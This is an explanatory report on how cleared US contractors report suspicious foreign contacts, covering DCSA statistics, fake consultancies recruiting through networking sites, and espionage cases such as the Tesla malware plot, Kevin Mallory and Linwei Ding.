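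A good argument for the immunity is that an FSO who risked a lawsuit with every report might withhold a real warning. But the immunity also means that a company faces almost no consequences for an unfair report, while failing to report can get it into trouble with its inspectors. A cautious FSO will therefore file when in doubt, and the employee suffers most of the harm if the report is wrong.

### Procedures, training and inspection

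A company must have a written procedure for SEAD 3 reports, and DCSA's inspectors have been able to check it since March 2022. Staff get security training before they first access classified information and refreshers later. USALearning's *Counterintelligence Awareness and Security Brief*, a government course, covers common suspicious activities that employees should report to the FSO, and the FSO can add the company's own instructions.

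DCSA decides how often to inspect each company and may arrive unannounced. During a review or investigation, the company must let officials interview employees in private and hand over personnel and security files on anyone under investigation. The company must also inspect itself at least once a year, and a senior manager must certify in writing that it did the inspection and fixed any problems it found.

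In May 2026 DCSA gathered the minimum standards for insider threat programs in one document, *Industrial Security Letter ISL 2026-01* (2026). A company must have a written plan and a senior official who runs the program. The official must be a US citizen with a clearance at the facility's level. The people who manage the program must take specialized training once, and DCSA's own curriculum for this includes a course on privacy and civil liberties. All cleared employees must take awareness training before they get access and every year afterwards. The company must cover the program in its annual self-inspection, and DCSA will also assess it.

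DCSA states that the letter doesn't have the force of law and only clarifies existing requirements. The letter covers the duty of companies and their cleared employees to report adverse information and signs of a potential threat, but it doesn't discuss suspicious contacts. A company could follow it closely and still tell its staff little about what happens to an employee who reports an approach.

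### What reporting costs

The official estimates leave out the cost of reporting contacts. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which added SEAD 3 to the contractor rules, estimated costs only for foreign travel reports and the related training. It put the cost of 483,681 travel reports a year, at half an hour each, at $16.81 million. Training would cost $0.99 million in the first year and $0.49 million a year after that. The first-year figure equals one hour of pay for each company's FSO, so it excludes the time employees spend in training.

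The department estimated that the whole rule would cost the public $10.52 million a year, or $150.26 million in present value. That is less than the cost of the travel reports alone because the department subtracted the savings produced by an unrelated change for some foreign-owned contractors. For comparison, the entire industrial security program cost contractors up to $1.486 billion in 2017.

After one commenter called the SEAD 3 estimate too low, the department conceded that it had counted only people with Secret clearances. Its proposed amendment, *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM); Amendment* (Federal Register, 2023), added those with Top Secret clearances, which raised the expected number of travel reports to 813,054 a year and their cost to $19.25 million. These figures are inconsistent because the number of reports rose by 68% and the cost by only 15%,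 although the department assumed the same half hour per report and the same pay grade as before. On those assumptions, the reports would cost about $28 million.

The amendment also raised the present value of the public cost to $267.4 million. The department added this multi-year figure to the one-year cost of $1.486 billion to get a new program cost of up to $1.753 billion. That total means little because the two figures cover different periods.

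Public comment on the amendment closed on 12 February 2024, but the amendment had not taken effect by 15 July 2026. The rule therefore still required companies to give DCSA "complete" information about whether they were protecting classified material. Among other changes, the amendment would instead require them to provide the information DCSA has "requested".

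## What do the reports show about who approaches cleared industry, and how?

In fiscal 2025, the most common foreign approaches in DCSA's annual assessment, *Targeting U.S. Technologies*, were requests to experts, such as an offer of paid consulting or an invitation to review a paper. Email was the most common means of contact, and nearly half of the approaches came from East Asia and the Pacific. A year earlier, the most common approach was sending a résumé. The assessment counts only approaches that employees noticed and reported, so a change between years may reflect what foreign collectors did or what employees chose to report.

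### From report to statistic

About 12,550 cleared facilities had to report suspicious contacts in fiscal 2021, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *How Foreign Intelligence Services Compromise, Exploit U.S. Technology*. That year DCSA counted a report only if its indicators made a real attempt "likely, very likely, or almost certain". In fiscal 2018, an even chance was enough. The stricter test mostly removes ambiguous reports, and a résumé is usually more ambiguous than a network intrusion, so the two years' shares aren't strictly comparable.

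DCSA's analysts base their work mainly on contractors' reports, but they also use finished intelligence from the Pentagon and other agencies, and cyber reporting when they have it. A classified companion report covers what DCSA can't publish. For fiscal 2025, the agency identified about 2,900 incidents from more than 22,000 reports.

DCSA then classifies the incidents in several ways:

- **Region** is the part of the world the collector appears to come from.
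- **Technology** is what the collector seemed to want, chosen from a standard list that had 29 categories in fiscal 2021.
- **Method of contact** is how the approach arrived, such as by email or through a form on the company's website.
- **Method of operation** is the ploy, such as a job application, a request to an expert, a business proposal or a cyberattack.

DCSA also records what kind of collector was involved, for example a company or an individual.

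The consulting firm's questionnaire to the radar engineer would be easy to classify in most of these ways. It came by email, exploited an expert, and concerned radar electronics. But the firm never named its client, so the region would be a guess.

Three more examples show how ordinary a counted incident can look. The details are invented, but each follows a pattern that DCSA has described.

A researcher at a cleared company writes AI software that finds vehicles in drone footage. A journal she has never heard of asks her by email to review a paper. She agrees, and the paper's author then asks how her own team's software copes with snow and camouflage. This would probably count as exploitation of experts, with software as the target. ExecutiveGov (2026), which summarized the fiscal 2025 results, listed peer reviews among the common requests to experts and AI-enabled software among the targets.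 DCSA's *Academic Solicitation*, an older guide for contractors, explained that people make such requests because the reviewer may inadvertently reveal something that helps the other side's research.

In fiscal 2021, DCSA attributed 35% of all "résumé submission" incidents to the Near East. These included students sending résumés to apply for postgraduate research at American centers that did sensitive or classified work.

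In the third approach, a trading company in East Asia uses the contact form on a drone manufacturer's website to offer to distribute the manufacturer's products in its region and to ask for detailed specifications. The offer may be genuine. DCSA described similar offers in its fiscal 2021 results, along with offers to manufacture contractors' products.

### Fiscal 2024 and 2025

The year in a report's title is one later than the fiscal year of its data. DCSA's *Now available* (2024) announced the "2024" report that November, with data from fiscal 2023. The "2025" report came out in January 2026 with data from fiscal 2024, which ended on 30 September 2024. DCSA announced the "2026" report, with data from fiscal 2025, on 17 September 2026. Because the last two both came out in 2026, "DCSA 2026" could refer to either report. The 21% share for exploitation of experts, quoted earlier with the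 radar engineer's case, is from the "2025" report.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Title and release | "2025" report, January 2026 | "2026" report, September 2026 |
| Leading method of operation | Résumé submission, 28% | Exploitation of experts, 28% |
| Exploitation of experts | 21% | 28% |
| Contact by email | 32% | 30% |
| East Asia and the Pacific | 43% | 48% |
| Near East | More than 19% | 19% |
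| Top three technologies (in no order) | Aeronautic systems, software, services and other products | Aeronautic systems, electronics, services and other products |

In a law firm's comparison on Mondaq of the last three reports, the share from East Asia and the Pacific rose throughout, while the Near East's fell.

The methods changed less suddenly than the table suggests. In fiscal 2021, résumés made up a third of reported attempts, more than twice the share of exploitation of experts, so that method's share was below 17%. By fiscal 2025, it had reached 28%. This seemingly gradual rise is better evidence of a real trend than a single change in the most common method would be.

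In January 2026, DCSA said its fiscal 2024 results showed a "significant shift toward human-focused tactics" and quoted a senior official who said that the threat had evolved. The older figures fit less well with that account, because résumés had already been the leading method three years earlier, with a larger share than in 2024. Any evidence of a shift toward people has to come from the growth in approaches to experts, not from the résumés in the announcement's headline.

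The ranking of methods also depends on how DCSA defines them. The older guide had a broad category, "academic solicitation", which covered requests for peer review, requests to consult with faculty, and attempts to place students in American laboratories. DCSA now counts peer reviews as exploitation of experts and many student applications as résumé submission. Under the broad category, some of the change between 2024 and 2025 would have happened inside it, and the ranking would not have shown a new top method. DCSA also uses "academic résumé" as a method of contact, with 15% of the total in fiscal 2025, so a student's résumé attached to an email could plausibly be counted under either "academic résumé" or email.

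The regional trend and the trend in methods may be partly the same trend. Since the Near East sent more than a third of the résumés that DCSA counted in 2021, a drop in student applications from there would probably lower both the region's share of contacts and the share made up of résumés. It would also raise every other share, including those for experts and for East Asia, even if the number of contacts from East Asia did not grow.

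Software was among the three most targeted technologies in fiscal 2021 and again in 2022, when GovConExec's *DCSA Identifies Electronics, Software, C4 as Most Targeted US Technologies* listed it with electronics and military command systems. It was still in the top three in 2024, but electronics replaced it in 2025. That change is weak evidence that foreign collectors have lost interest in software. The top three categories made up only 41% of reporting in 2025, so the fourth could be just behind, and one of the three, "services and other products", sounds like a catch-all. Because only cleared companies report to DCSA, the figures would also miss most approaches to AI lab staff.

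### Real applicants and hidden clients

Many of the people who send résumés may be sincere applicants. Nearly 27% of the suspicious contacts in fiscal 2021 involved people from the Near East and from South and Central Asia who were looking for advanced degrees or jobs at cleared contractors. DCSA's test requires analysts to think a collection attempt is likely, but the published shares don't show how many of these applicants later turned out to work for a foreign service. A professor also can't use them to estimate the chance that the next foreign applicant is a spy, because nobody counts all the applications that went unreported.

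Intent is also hard to establish because it can change. ODNI's *Non-Traditional Collectors* (2026), a government guide to people who collect information through academic or business positions, warns that they may act "wittingly or unwittingly". It acknowledges that foreign researchers and professionals make valuable contributions, but adds that China and Iran may require or pressure their citizens abroad to report on their research or identify American experts. A student could therefore apply in good faith and come under pressure only after he arrives. Security offices thus have reason to care about what a person asks for once he is in the laboratory, since his application can't show this.

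The regional shares can also mislead, because a collector who works through an intermediary may appear to come from the intermediary's country. ExecutiveGov reported that some foreign entities used front companies to get around sanctions and export controls, and ODNI notes that non-traditional collectors can include US citizens. If the radar engineer's consulting firm is in Ohio and its client is in Asia, her report may add nothing to Asia's share. The regional figures are therefore a better guide to where visible approaches come from than to which governments are behind them.

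### What employees don't notice

Some approaches are easier to notice and report than others. An employee who gets a strange email can forward it to the FSO in a few seconds, and several people in a hiring department may see the same résumé. A conversation at a playground leaves nothing to forward, and the employee may not realize for months that anything was wrong with it. Email, academic résumés and web forms, which all leave a written record, together accounted for 59% of contacts in fiscal 2025. The official whom DCSA quoted in January concluded that the front line was now "the inbox and the HR department", which may be right, but those are also the places where a suspicious approach is easiest to catch.

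Comparisons with hacking are even less reliable. In the fiscal 2021 report, DCSA assessed cyber threats only "when reporting was available", and a company can't report an intrusion it hasn't detected. So if cyberattacks make up a small share of the reports, it could mean that foreign services preferred to approach people, or that they hacked companies without being detected.

In its report on fiscal 2018, DCSA wrote that it could not estimate "in this forum" the volume or targets of foreign activity that went unnoticed or unreported. The wording leaves open whether the classified edition has an estimate. Because the targets of the missed activity are unknown, the ranking of technologies is uncertain as well as the total. For example, an aircraft parts company that trains its staff well may send in many reports, while a software company that is equally attractive to foreign collectors but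 has only a part-time FSO may send in few.

Inspections could reduce such differences between companies, but they are too rare. According to GAO, Congress's auditor, DCSA conducts fewer than 40% of its required inspections of contractor facilities. GAO also found that the IT system DCSA uses to oversee contractors lacks the analytic tools to identify risks and regional trends easily. This criticism concerns inspections rather than the coding of contact reports, but DCSA would need similar tools to tell whether a company that files few reports is rarely targeted or just inattentive.

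### How a warning can change the shares

A warning about one method can raise that method's share of reports even if foreign collectors don't change their behavior. For example, employees who have just learned that paid consulting offers can be a cover for spying will report offers they would have ignored before.

The effect doesn't have to be large to produce the change in DCSA's table. Take 100 incidents in the proportions of fiscal 2024, so that 21 are approaches to experts, 28 are résumés and 51 are something else. Suppose that employees had been reporting two in ten of the approaches to experts, and after a warning they report three in ten. That adds about ten incidents, if DCSA accepts the extra reports at the same rate as before:

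- Experts: 31 of 110 incidents, or 28%.
- Résumés: 28 of 110 incidents, or 25%.

Experts now rank first, with the same share they actually had in fiscal 2025. If all ten extra incidents came from East Asia and the Pacific, that region's share would rise from 43% to 48%, which also matches the fiscal 2025 figure. The assumption is extreme, and the match doesn't show that this is what happened, because ten additional real approaches would produce identical figures. The published shares alone therefore can't distinguish more spying from better reporting.

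The most obvious such warning came too late to explain the change. In January 2026, four months after fiscal 2025 had ended, DCSA released the fiscal 2024 results and started an awareness campaign, "Your Work is Their Target", in which it asked companies to update their training on résumés, consulting requests and other human approaches. Another warning, *Safeguarding Academia* (2025), from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), appeared only about five weeks before the end of fiscal 2025. Companies may have run their own training earlier, but there is no direct evidence that a warning caused the rise in reports about experts.

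The NCSC document also gives some support to the view that the rise is real. Its warning that China tries to recruit American experts in AI, quantum technology and other fields doesn't depend on the shares in DCSA's table, though the two agencies may have drawn on some of the same reports. On balance, foreign collectors are probably approaching experts more often than they did in 2021, but how much more often is unknown.

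The fiscal 2026 figures will be harder to interpret, because DCSA's campaign ran for eight months of that year. If reports about résumés and experts go up again, the agency could check whether its advice was the reason by asking a sample of companies to count all the unsolicited consulting requests their engineers received, reported or not, and to repeat the count the next year. If requests stayed flat while reports rose, the campaign would be the likelier explanation.

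## How are technology workers approached through professional networking sites?

On a networking site, the approach usually looks like an offer of part-time work. A recruiter or consultant pays for a short report on a harmless subject, moves the conversation to an encrypted messaging app, and then asks for information that isn't public. Western security agencies have described this sequence mainly in warnings to government and military staff. There is less public evidence about technology workers, but it suggests the same method.

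### From job advertisement to inside information

The FBI's *Safeguarding Our Secrets* gives the fullest official description of these approaches. It is the American edition of a bulletin issued on 3 June 2026 by the domestic security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). According to the bulletin, officers of China's military intelligence services pose as staff of consultancies, think tanks or recruitment firms outside China. They advertise for analysts on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork, then rank the résumés by each applicant's likely access to sensitive information.

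The table shows the sequence as the applicant sees it. The signs in the last column come from the bulletin and the longer list in the Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets*.

| Stage | What the applicant experiences | What she could notice |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | An advertisement for analyst work | The company has almost no history, or wants an "expert" with little experience |
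| Interview | A video call, if there is one | The recruiter asks about her contacts and access |
| Trial report | A short paper on a general topic, such as trade | Nobody names the client |
| Later requests | The client wants "more privileged" information | She could answer only from what she learned at work |
| Payment | A few hundred to several thousand dollars per report | The money comes from someone she has never dealt with |

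The bulletin places the move to an encrypted app "at some point" in the process, while Canada's additional advice warns that recruiters leave the original site at the earliest opportunity. After that, the networking site can't see the messages, so it is less able to spot the pattern or warn other users.

The best time for an applicant to report the contact is when she is asked for a trial report and nobody will name the client. By then she has written nothing, or only a summary of public material, and her security office can check the company before she goes further. New Zealand's security service (NZSIS) observed in its *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* notice that people have often already shared information they otherwise wouldn't have by the time they realize who they are dealing with.

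The Justice Department found that one group of fake consultancies used contracts and confidentiality agreements to look legitimate. An employee who has signed such an agreement may take longer to report the contact because she thinks it bars her from telling her security officer, so employers should cover this in training.

### What is known about technology workers

The bulletin's list of people at risk includes clearance holders, military personnel, academics and journalists, but not engineers at technology companies. The most specific public link to AI comes from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. In a May memo, FDD (2025) described a network of five companies, four of them apparently fake. One had advertised on Craigslist that February for "Recently Laid-Off U.S. Government Employees". Max Lesser, the analyst who found the network, said its firms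 were also targeting AI researchers, according to The Japan Times (2025).

The evidence for that second group is slight. A fake headhunting firm called Dustrategy posted a "case study" about an AI researcher on its website, then removed the page by 18 March 2025. FDD inferred from the case study that the firm was probably looking for AI researchers. Most of the job advertisements that FDD described sought people with policy or government experience.

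In 2023 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that Chinese state actors had approached an estimated 20,000 Britons on LinkedIn in the hope of stealing industrial or technological secrets. He thought AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology businesses were at particular risk, according to a Guardian story quoted in Slashdot's *20,000 Britons Approached By Chinese Agents On LinkedIn, Says MI5 Head*. Roman Rozhavsky, who runs the FBI's counterintelligence division, said in a video that fake consultancies first request research papers and later ask for classified data or proprietary company information, according to a summary by the law firm Steptoe on Mondaq. Foreign actors also want source code.

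An AI lab employee could face the same escalation as the radar engineer. A client might first pay her for a summary of published papers on efficient training, then ask which of those methods her own lab tried and dropped. Labs rarely publish their failed experiments, so her answer could save a competitor months of work, even though the question sounds like a request for her opinion.

### MI5's figures and "Think Before You Link"

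MI5's estimates are hard to compare because they cover different groups and periods. In 2021, MI5 put the number of government officials approached through malicious profiles at 10,000 over five years, according to techUK (2021), a trade association. A year later, the University of Portsmouth (2022) gave a figure of over 10,000 people "from across business and society" in a single year. The 20,000 figure followed in 2023, but it doesn't show that approaches doubled.

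It is also unclear what MI5 counts as an approach. If an unanswered connection request is enough, many of the 20,000 may never have replied to a spy. Luke de Pulford, who runs an international alliance of legislators critical of China, said in *How Chinese spies seek state secrets with LinkedIn ‘headhunters’* that China sends "tens of thousands of messages" and needs only one or two replies to make the effort worthwhile. If he is right, a huge number of approaches could produce very few recruits, and an employee who gets such a message has no reason to feel singled out or embarrassed.

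Britain's main response has been "Think Before You Link", a campaign that its protective security agency (now the National Protective Security Authority, or NPSA) launched across the civil service in April 2021. In CPNI's *Think Before You Link* (2021), the agency, then called CPNI, explained that its security and behavioral science experts had designed it. The advice also covers people in companies and universities who have access to commercially sensitive technology. The poster in NPSA's *Think before you link* condenses it to four steps:

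1. **Recognise** whether you know the profile.
2. **Realise** the potential threat.
3. **Report** the profile to your security manager.
4. **Remove** it from your network.

The FBI has published an American version with the same four steps. The last two are to report the contact and then remove it. This order is sensible because an employee who removes the contact first may lose messages that her security office needs.

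The first step is of limited use because people join professional networks partly to meet strangers, so an unfamiliar recruiter is normal there. The British Security Institute gives more specific warning signs, such as a company with no verifiable information online, a role with no concrete details, and attempts to rush the target onto another messaging service. Employees also have to know which information they shouldn't share, but in a later University of Portsmouth study of British professionals, 22% didn't understand what counts as confidential.

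### Who runs the fake firms?

On 10 June 2026, a week after the Five Eyes bulletin, the Justice Department announced that federal authorities had seized 13 internet domains belonging to fake consulting companies and nonprofits. Investigators alleged in an affidavit that the operators had been creating the sites since November 2023. The operators used stolen identities and AI-generated photographs, paid fairly large sums for reports, and pressed applicants for "insider" information. Some of their work was careless. *FBI Web Domain Seizures Highlight China's Virtual Espionage Strategy* (2026), from the think tank FDD, points out that one company's supposed staff had the names of characters in the film *Anchorman*.

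The extent of the Chinese state's control over these sites is less certain. The Justice Department attributed them to "suspected Chinese agents" in its headline, though FBI officials quoted in the same announcement blamed China's intelligence services outright. The operators denied that any foreign government was involved. An affidavit for a seizure warrant is an investigator's sworn account, and a judge normally rules on it without hearing from the other side. The Five Eyes agencies blamed Chinese military intelligence without qualification, but they published no evidence that outsiders could check.

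FDD's published evidence is much stronger on who built the websites than on why. All five sites in the 2025 network ran on one server that belonged to the Chinese company Tencent and apparently hosted nothing else. Four shared a security certificate. An error message on Dustrategy's site exposed a database table named after Smiao Intelligence, the one company in the network that seemed to be real. This is good evidence that a single party in China set up all five sites, but it doesn't show who paid for them or what happened to the information. FDD called the network a "likely" intelligence operation. The Hungarian news site 444 reported that Reuters could not establish a link to the Chinese government or find out whether the firms had recruited any former federal employees.

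China denies these allegations. Its London embassy called the Five Eyes bulletin "entirely fabricated", according to Security Buzz's *Five Eyes Warns Chinese Intelligence Is Using Job Platforms to Recruit Sources*. When CNN investigated the fake firms, its Washington embassy complained of a "so-called 'Chinese spy' narrative", according to NDTV's *Chinese Spies Using Fake Jobs On LinkedIn To Get US Government Information*.

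Chinese state involvement is still probable in at least some of these cases. The operators of the seized sites paid applicants for reports on subjects of interest to Beijing, whereas an ordinary job scam takes applicants' money, so somebody evidently wanted the reports. Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean who used a fake consultancy in the same way, pleaded guilty in the United States to acting as an agent of China. But a private research firm with Chinese customers might look much the same from outside, and employees can't be expected to tell the difference before reporting a request.

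The seizures haven't ended the problem. Lesser told CNN that he had found more than 100 other similar domains, many still active months after he first reported them. *Suspicious Firms Still Seek Professionals With Military and Government Experience* (2026), from the think tank FDD, describes four more suspicious sites, all registered that year, though FDD acknowledged that nothing concrete tied them to Chinese intelligence. FDD found the sites because Bill Hayton, a China specialist, had publicly asked whether one of them was a front, and that site's technical records led to the others. An employee's report of one suspicious site can likewise help a company's security team find more.

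### When the English is perfect

Bad English once exposed many of these firms. FDD (2025) described a network dating from 2021 whose websites were written in stilted prose full of grammatical mistakes. One site listed its chief executive as "John Doe". FDD saw no sign that the operators had used AI.

A language model can help someone who writes poor English produce fluent messages and keep the same polished tone for weeks. Rozhavsky warned that fraudulent companies' communications now often appear free of language errors, according to Steptoe's summary. Canada advises that a reverse image search can often trace a fake recruiter's picture, but photographs have become harder to check because an AI-generated face has no original to find. All four sites that FDD described in July 2026 used Lovable, an AI website builder.

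Canada's list of warning signs still includes spelling mistakes. They may still be worth noticing, but good spelling no longer suggests that a recruiter is honest. Mistakes were never strong evidence that a recruiter is dishonest, since many honest recruiters write English as a second language. Training that relies on bad English will therefore miss well-written approaches and produce needless reports about foreigners.

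Fluently written websites can still contain false details that are easy to check, however. One of the four sites gave a charity number that belonged to an unrelated London charity, listed phone numbers that regulators reserve for film and television, and advertised "recent" publications dated months in the future. An applicant might not check any of this, but a security officer could in half an hour. The applicant will also see what the client eventually asks for, however well the messages are written.

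### Which combinations should trigger a report?

Genuine recruiters also flatter people, stress urgency, prefer messaging apps and often withhold the client's name until a candidate is interested. Expert networks, the legitimate firms that sell specialists' time, may not name their clients either. MI5 has said that the companies behind the "geopolitical reports" are sometimes genuine and sometimes fictitious, so confirming that a company exists doesn't show that the approach is legitimate.

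A hypothetical example shows why a single sign isn't enough. Suppose a lab's staff receive 20,000 recruiting messages a year, of which 20 are hostile, and that every hostile sender and half the honest recruiters hide the client. A rule to report every unnamed client would produce about 10,000 reports, of which one in 500 would involve a hostile sender. Now suppose that all 20 hostile senders also offer money for a written report, but only one honest recruiter in 200 does both. A rule that required both signs would produce about 120 reports, few enough for a security team to look into them all, and one in six would involve a hostile sender.

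The agencies list warning signs but don't rank them. A reasonable rule would treat one kind of request as enough by itself: an employee should report anyone who asks for non-public information about her employer's work, or offers more money for it, even if she has refused. She should also report any of these combinations before she writes or says anything more:

- The client stays unnamed after she asks, and the paid work is close to her job.
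- She can't verify the company, and the recruiter is in a hurry to leave the networking site.
- The recruiter asks more about her access and contacts than about her skills, and offers unusually high pay.
- She has done paid work for a consultancy, and the money comes in cryptocurrency or from a person with no clear connection to it.

A foreign name, clumsy English or an address in Singapore shouldn't add to the score. Fake firms often claim to be in Singapore, but thousands of real firms are based there.

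The rule will still miss a patient collector who works through a real company, pays from its own account and asks only for opinions at first. It will also flag some honest consultants who are vague about their clients. Those cases need only a short check by the security office, which can tell the employee to go ahead if the company is real and the questions don't concern her employer's work.

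## What do espionage cases show about reported and unreported approaches?

Public cases are good evidence that an early report can stop a recruitment, and that people who hide foreign contacts can go to prison even without proof that they passed on classified information. We can't reliably estimate from these cases how often people report, because most reported approaches never reach a court. In the six cases below, one employee reported the approach to his company within days, one man told the government part of the story, and the other four carried on until investigators stepped in.

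### The Tesla employee

In July 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian, sent a WhatsApp message to a Tesla employee in Nevada whom he knew from 2016, and proposed a visit. According to an FBI agent's sworn account in the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Egor Igorevich Kriuchkov* (2020), Kriuchkov first drove the employee and two companions to Lake Tahoe, paid for everything and tried to stay out of the photographs. On the evening of 3 August he took the employee to a bar, stacked their phones at arm's length and explained the purpose of his visit. He said he worked for a "group" that would pay the employee $500,000 to put malware into his company's network. The group would then copy the company's data and threaten to publish it unless the company paid a ransom. Kriuchkov told him to think it over for a few days and not to tell anyone.

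The employee told the company's security office, and the company told the FBI, all in less than four days and in time for agents to watch and record the two men's next meeting on 7 August. Court documents withheld the company's name, but chief executive Elon Musk acknowledged that Tesla was the target, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian to be Deported After Failed Tesla Ransomware Plot*.

The employee kept meeting Kriuchkov for two weeks while the FBI listened. Kriuchkov had an associate discuss payment by phone, promised an advance in Bitcoin, and gave the employee a phone for contacting the group. The FBI arrested him in Los Angeles on 22 August. He pleaded guilty the following March to conspiracy to damage a protected computer. The judge sentenced him to ten months, roughly the time he had already served, and ordered him to repay about $14,825 for the company's time. He then faced deportation.

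The Justice Department's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* gives the bribe as $1 million, but the judge put it at $500,000. Kriuchkov offered $500,000 at a bar, and the employee asked for $1 million on 7 August, while the FBI was recording.

In the Justice Department's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*, an official said the quick response of the company and the FBI prevented a major theft of data. That seems fair. Kriuchkov said the malware would take ten to twelve days to write once they had a deal. If that was true, the FBI knew about the plan before the malware existed.

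The case is less useful as a guide to ordinary foreign recruitment. Prosecutors never alleged that the Russian government was involved, and the request was so plainly criminal that the employee needed no training to recognize it. The radar engineer in the invented consulting case never got such a clear signal. A duty to report foreign contacts probably wouldn't have helped much in the Kriuchkov case, since an old acquaintance who visits isn't necessarily a close contact. The important step was the employee's report of what Kriuchkov had asked him to do.

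### Kevin Mallory's partial report

Kevin Mallory had been a CIA case officer and a Defense Intelligence Agency officer. By February 2017 he was running a consulting business from his home in Virginia and had missed at least two mortgage payments. A supposed recruiter then wrote to him on LinkedIn and introduced him to "Michael Yang", who claimed to work for a Shanghai think tank.

The table combines the appeals court's account in *US v. Kevin Mallory* (Niemeyer, 2022) with FBI agent Stephen Green's affidavit in *United States of America v. Kevin Patrick Mallory* (Green, 2017).

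| 2017 | What Mallory did | What he told Americans |
|---|---|---|
| March | Met Yang in Shanghai, emailed him nine unclassified pages and took $10,000 | Asked former CIA colleagues to put him in touch with a department there |
| April | Went back, and took $15,000 and a phone set up for encrypted messages | Told customs officers that the phone was a gift for his wife |
| Late April | Had classified documents scanned onto a memory card | Asked a CIA acquaintance again for a meeting |
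| 1–5 May | Used the phone to send Yang classified documents | |
| 12 May | | Told a CIA investigator that he had met people he took for Chinese intelligence officers |
| 24 May | | Showed the FBI the phone, but denied sending any classified documents |

Much of what he told the FBI was true. He named his contacts, described his trips and payments, and explained how the phone worked, but he left out the classified documents. While he was demonstrating the phone, messages he thought it had deleted appeared on the screen. In one, he offered to bring Yang "the remainder of the documents" in June. He told the agents that he had only been stringing Yang along. Investigators later recovered messages in which he told Yang that "my object is to be paid" and explained that he had blacked out a Top Secret marking.

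The FBI arrested him on 22 June. A jury found him guilty on all four counts in 2018, but the judge threw out two of them because prosecutors hadn't shown that those charges belonged in that district. He received 20 years for conspiring to pass defense information and a concurrent five years for lying to federal agents. The appeals court upheld the result.

It isn't clear why he went to the CIA. Prosecutors said he was preparing an excuse in case anyone asked about his Chinese contacts, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-CIA Contractor Found Guilty of Giving Secrets to China*. The dates partly support them. He renewed his request after customs officers found $16,500 in undeclared cash in his bags, and he sent the classified documents before he met the investigator. But he first contacted former colleagues after the March trip, before the customs search. He may have been undecided at that point,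 or he may have wanted names at the CIA to offer Yang. His early messages fit any of these explanations.

Whichever is right, he no longer had a clearance holder's duty to report, because his clearance had ended in October 2012, but he still knew many secrets. Employers have the same gap with people who leave, including those who never held a clearance.

### Three hidden relationships

Candace Claiborne's job as an office management specialist at the State Department required her to report any contact with people suspected of working for foreign intelligence. According to the Justice Department's *Former State Department Employee Sentenced for Conspiring with Chinese Agents*, two Chinese agents gave her and her family tens of thousands of dollars in cash and benefits over five years, including vacations, a furnished apartment and tuition at a fashion school. In return, she gave them copies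 of internal documents on economics and official visits.

She told a co-conspirator that the two men were "spies", so she knew who they were. She still misled both the State Department's background investigators and the FBI, and then told her co-conspirators to delete the evidence.

Prosecutors built the case around this concealment. They first charged her with obstructing an official proceeding and lying to the FBI, according to the Justice Department's *State Department Employee Arrested and Charged With Concealing Extensive Contacts*. In April 2019 she pleaded guilty to conspiracy to defraud the United States by lying to investigators and hiding her contacts and gifts. The government never had to prove at trial that the documents contained national defense secrets. She got 40 months in prison and a $40,000 fine.

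Shapour Moinian, a retired Army helicopter pilot, worked for several cleared contractors and for the Defense Department. He admitted taking thousands of dollars from representatives of the Chinese government for aviation information from his employers, according to the Justice Department (2022). He and his wife smuggled cash into the United States.

On government background questionnaires in July 2017 and March 2020, Moinian denied that he had any close or continuing contact with foreign nationals or that any foreign national had offered him a job. The Justice Department first charged him over those false answers and later added a charge of acting as an agent of a foreign government. He pleaded guilty to both offenses. The Justice Department's *Former U.S. Military Pilot Sentenced for Acting as Paid Agent* gives his sentence as 20 months.

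Jinchao Wei was a machinist's mate on the USS Essex, a Navy assault ship based in San Diego. In February 2022 a Chinese intelligence officer contacted him through social media, posing as a naval enthusiast who worked for a state-owned Chinese shipbuilder, according to The Washington Times (2026). Even that cover story gave Wei something to report, because a foreign state shipbuilder has an obvious use for what a sailor knows about American ships. A sailor should report such a contact as soon as the questions turn to his own ship.

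Wei sold the officer information about Navy ships for $12,000. Authorities arrested him as he arrived for work in August 2023, about 18 months after the first contact. A jury convicted him on six of seven counts, the Times of San Diego (2026) reported. He received a 200-month prison sentence, according to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to 200 Months for Spying for China*.

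### Linwei Ding's outside work

The case closest to an AI lab's concerns is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. According to Reuters, he was secretly working for two Chinese companies. The case is not known to have begun with a stranger on a networking site. On 29 January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The case involved thousands of pages of confidential information about Google's AI technology, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. At conviction, he faced up to 15 years in prison on each espionage count and 10 on each theft count.

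None of the 14 counts was for hiding his work for the Chinese companies. The federal rules for clearance holders don't cover ordinary engineering jobs at a technology company, so a company that wants to know about work like his has to ask its employees.

A duty to report suspicious approaches would have fit this case poorly, because someone who agrees to work for another company is unlikely to find his new employer suspicious. A rule requiring him to disclose outside jobs, investments and offers would apply whether or not he thought anything was wrong. It would also cover a second job with an American competitor, which could want the same documents.

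### Failing to report, lying and passing information

These cases involve several kinds of wrongdoing with very different penalties. The table gives the maximum prison term for one count of each crime.

| What the person did | Federal law or rule | Maximum consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Did not report a contact | SEAD 3 or an agency's own rule | Loss of clearance, and often of the job |
| Knowingly lied to the government about a contact | 18 U.S.C. § 1001 | Five years |
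| Acted as an agent of a foreign government | 18 U.S.C. § 951 | Ten years |
| Stole trade secrets | 18 U.S.C. § 1832 | Ten years |
| Committed economic espionage, which is trade secret theft to benefit a foreign government | 18 U.S.C. § 1831 | 15 years |
| Gave national defense information to a foreign government | 18 U.S.C. § 794 | Life |

Failing to report is normally an administrative matter. None of the five people convicted of working with foreign contacts went to prison only for failing to report. If Claiborne had met the agents without reporting it, and had neither given nor accepted anything, she would have broken her agency's rule and might well have lost her clearance, but prosecutors would have had little to charge her with.

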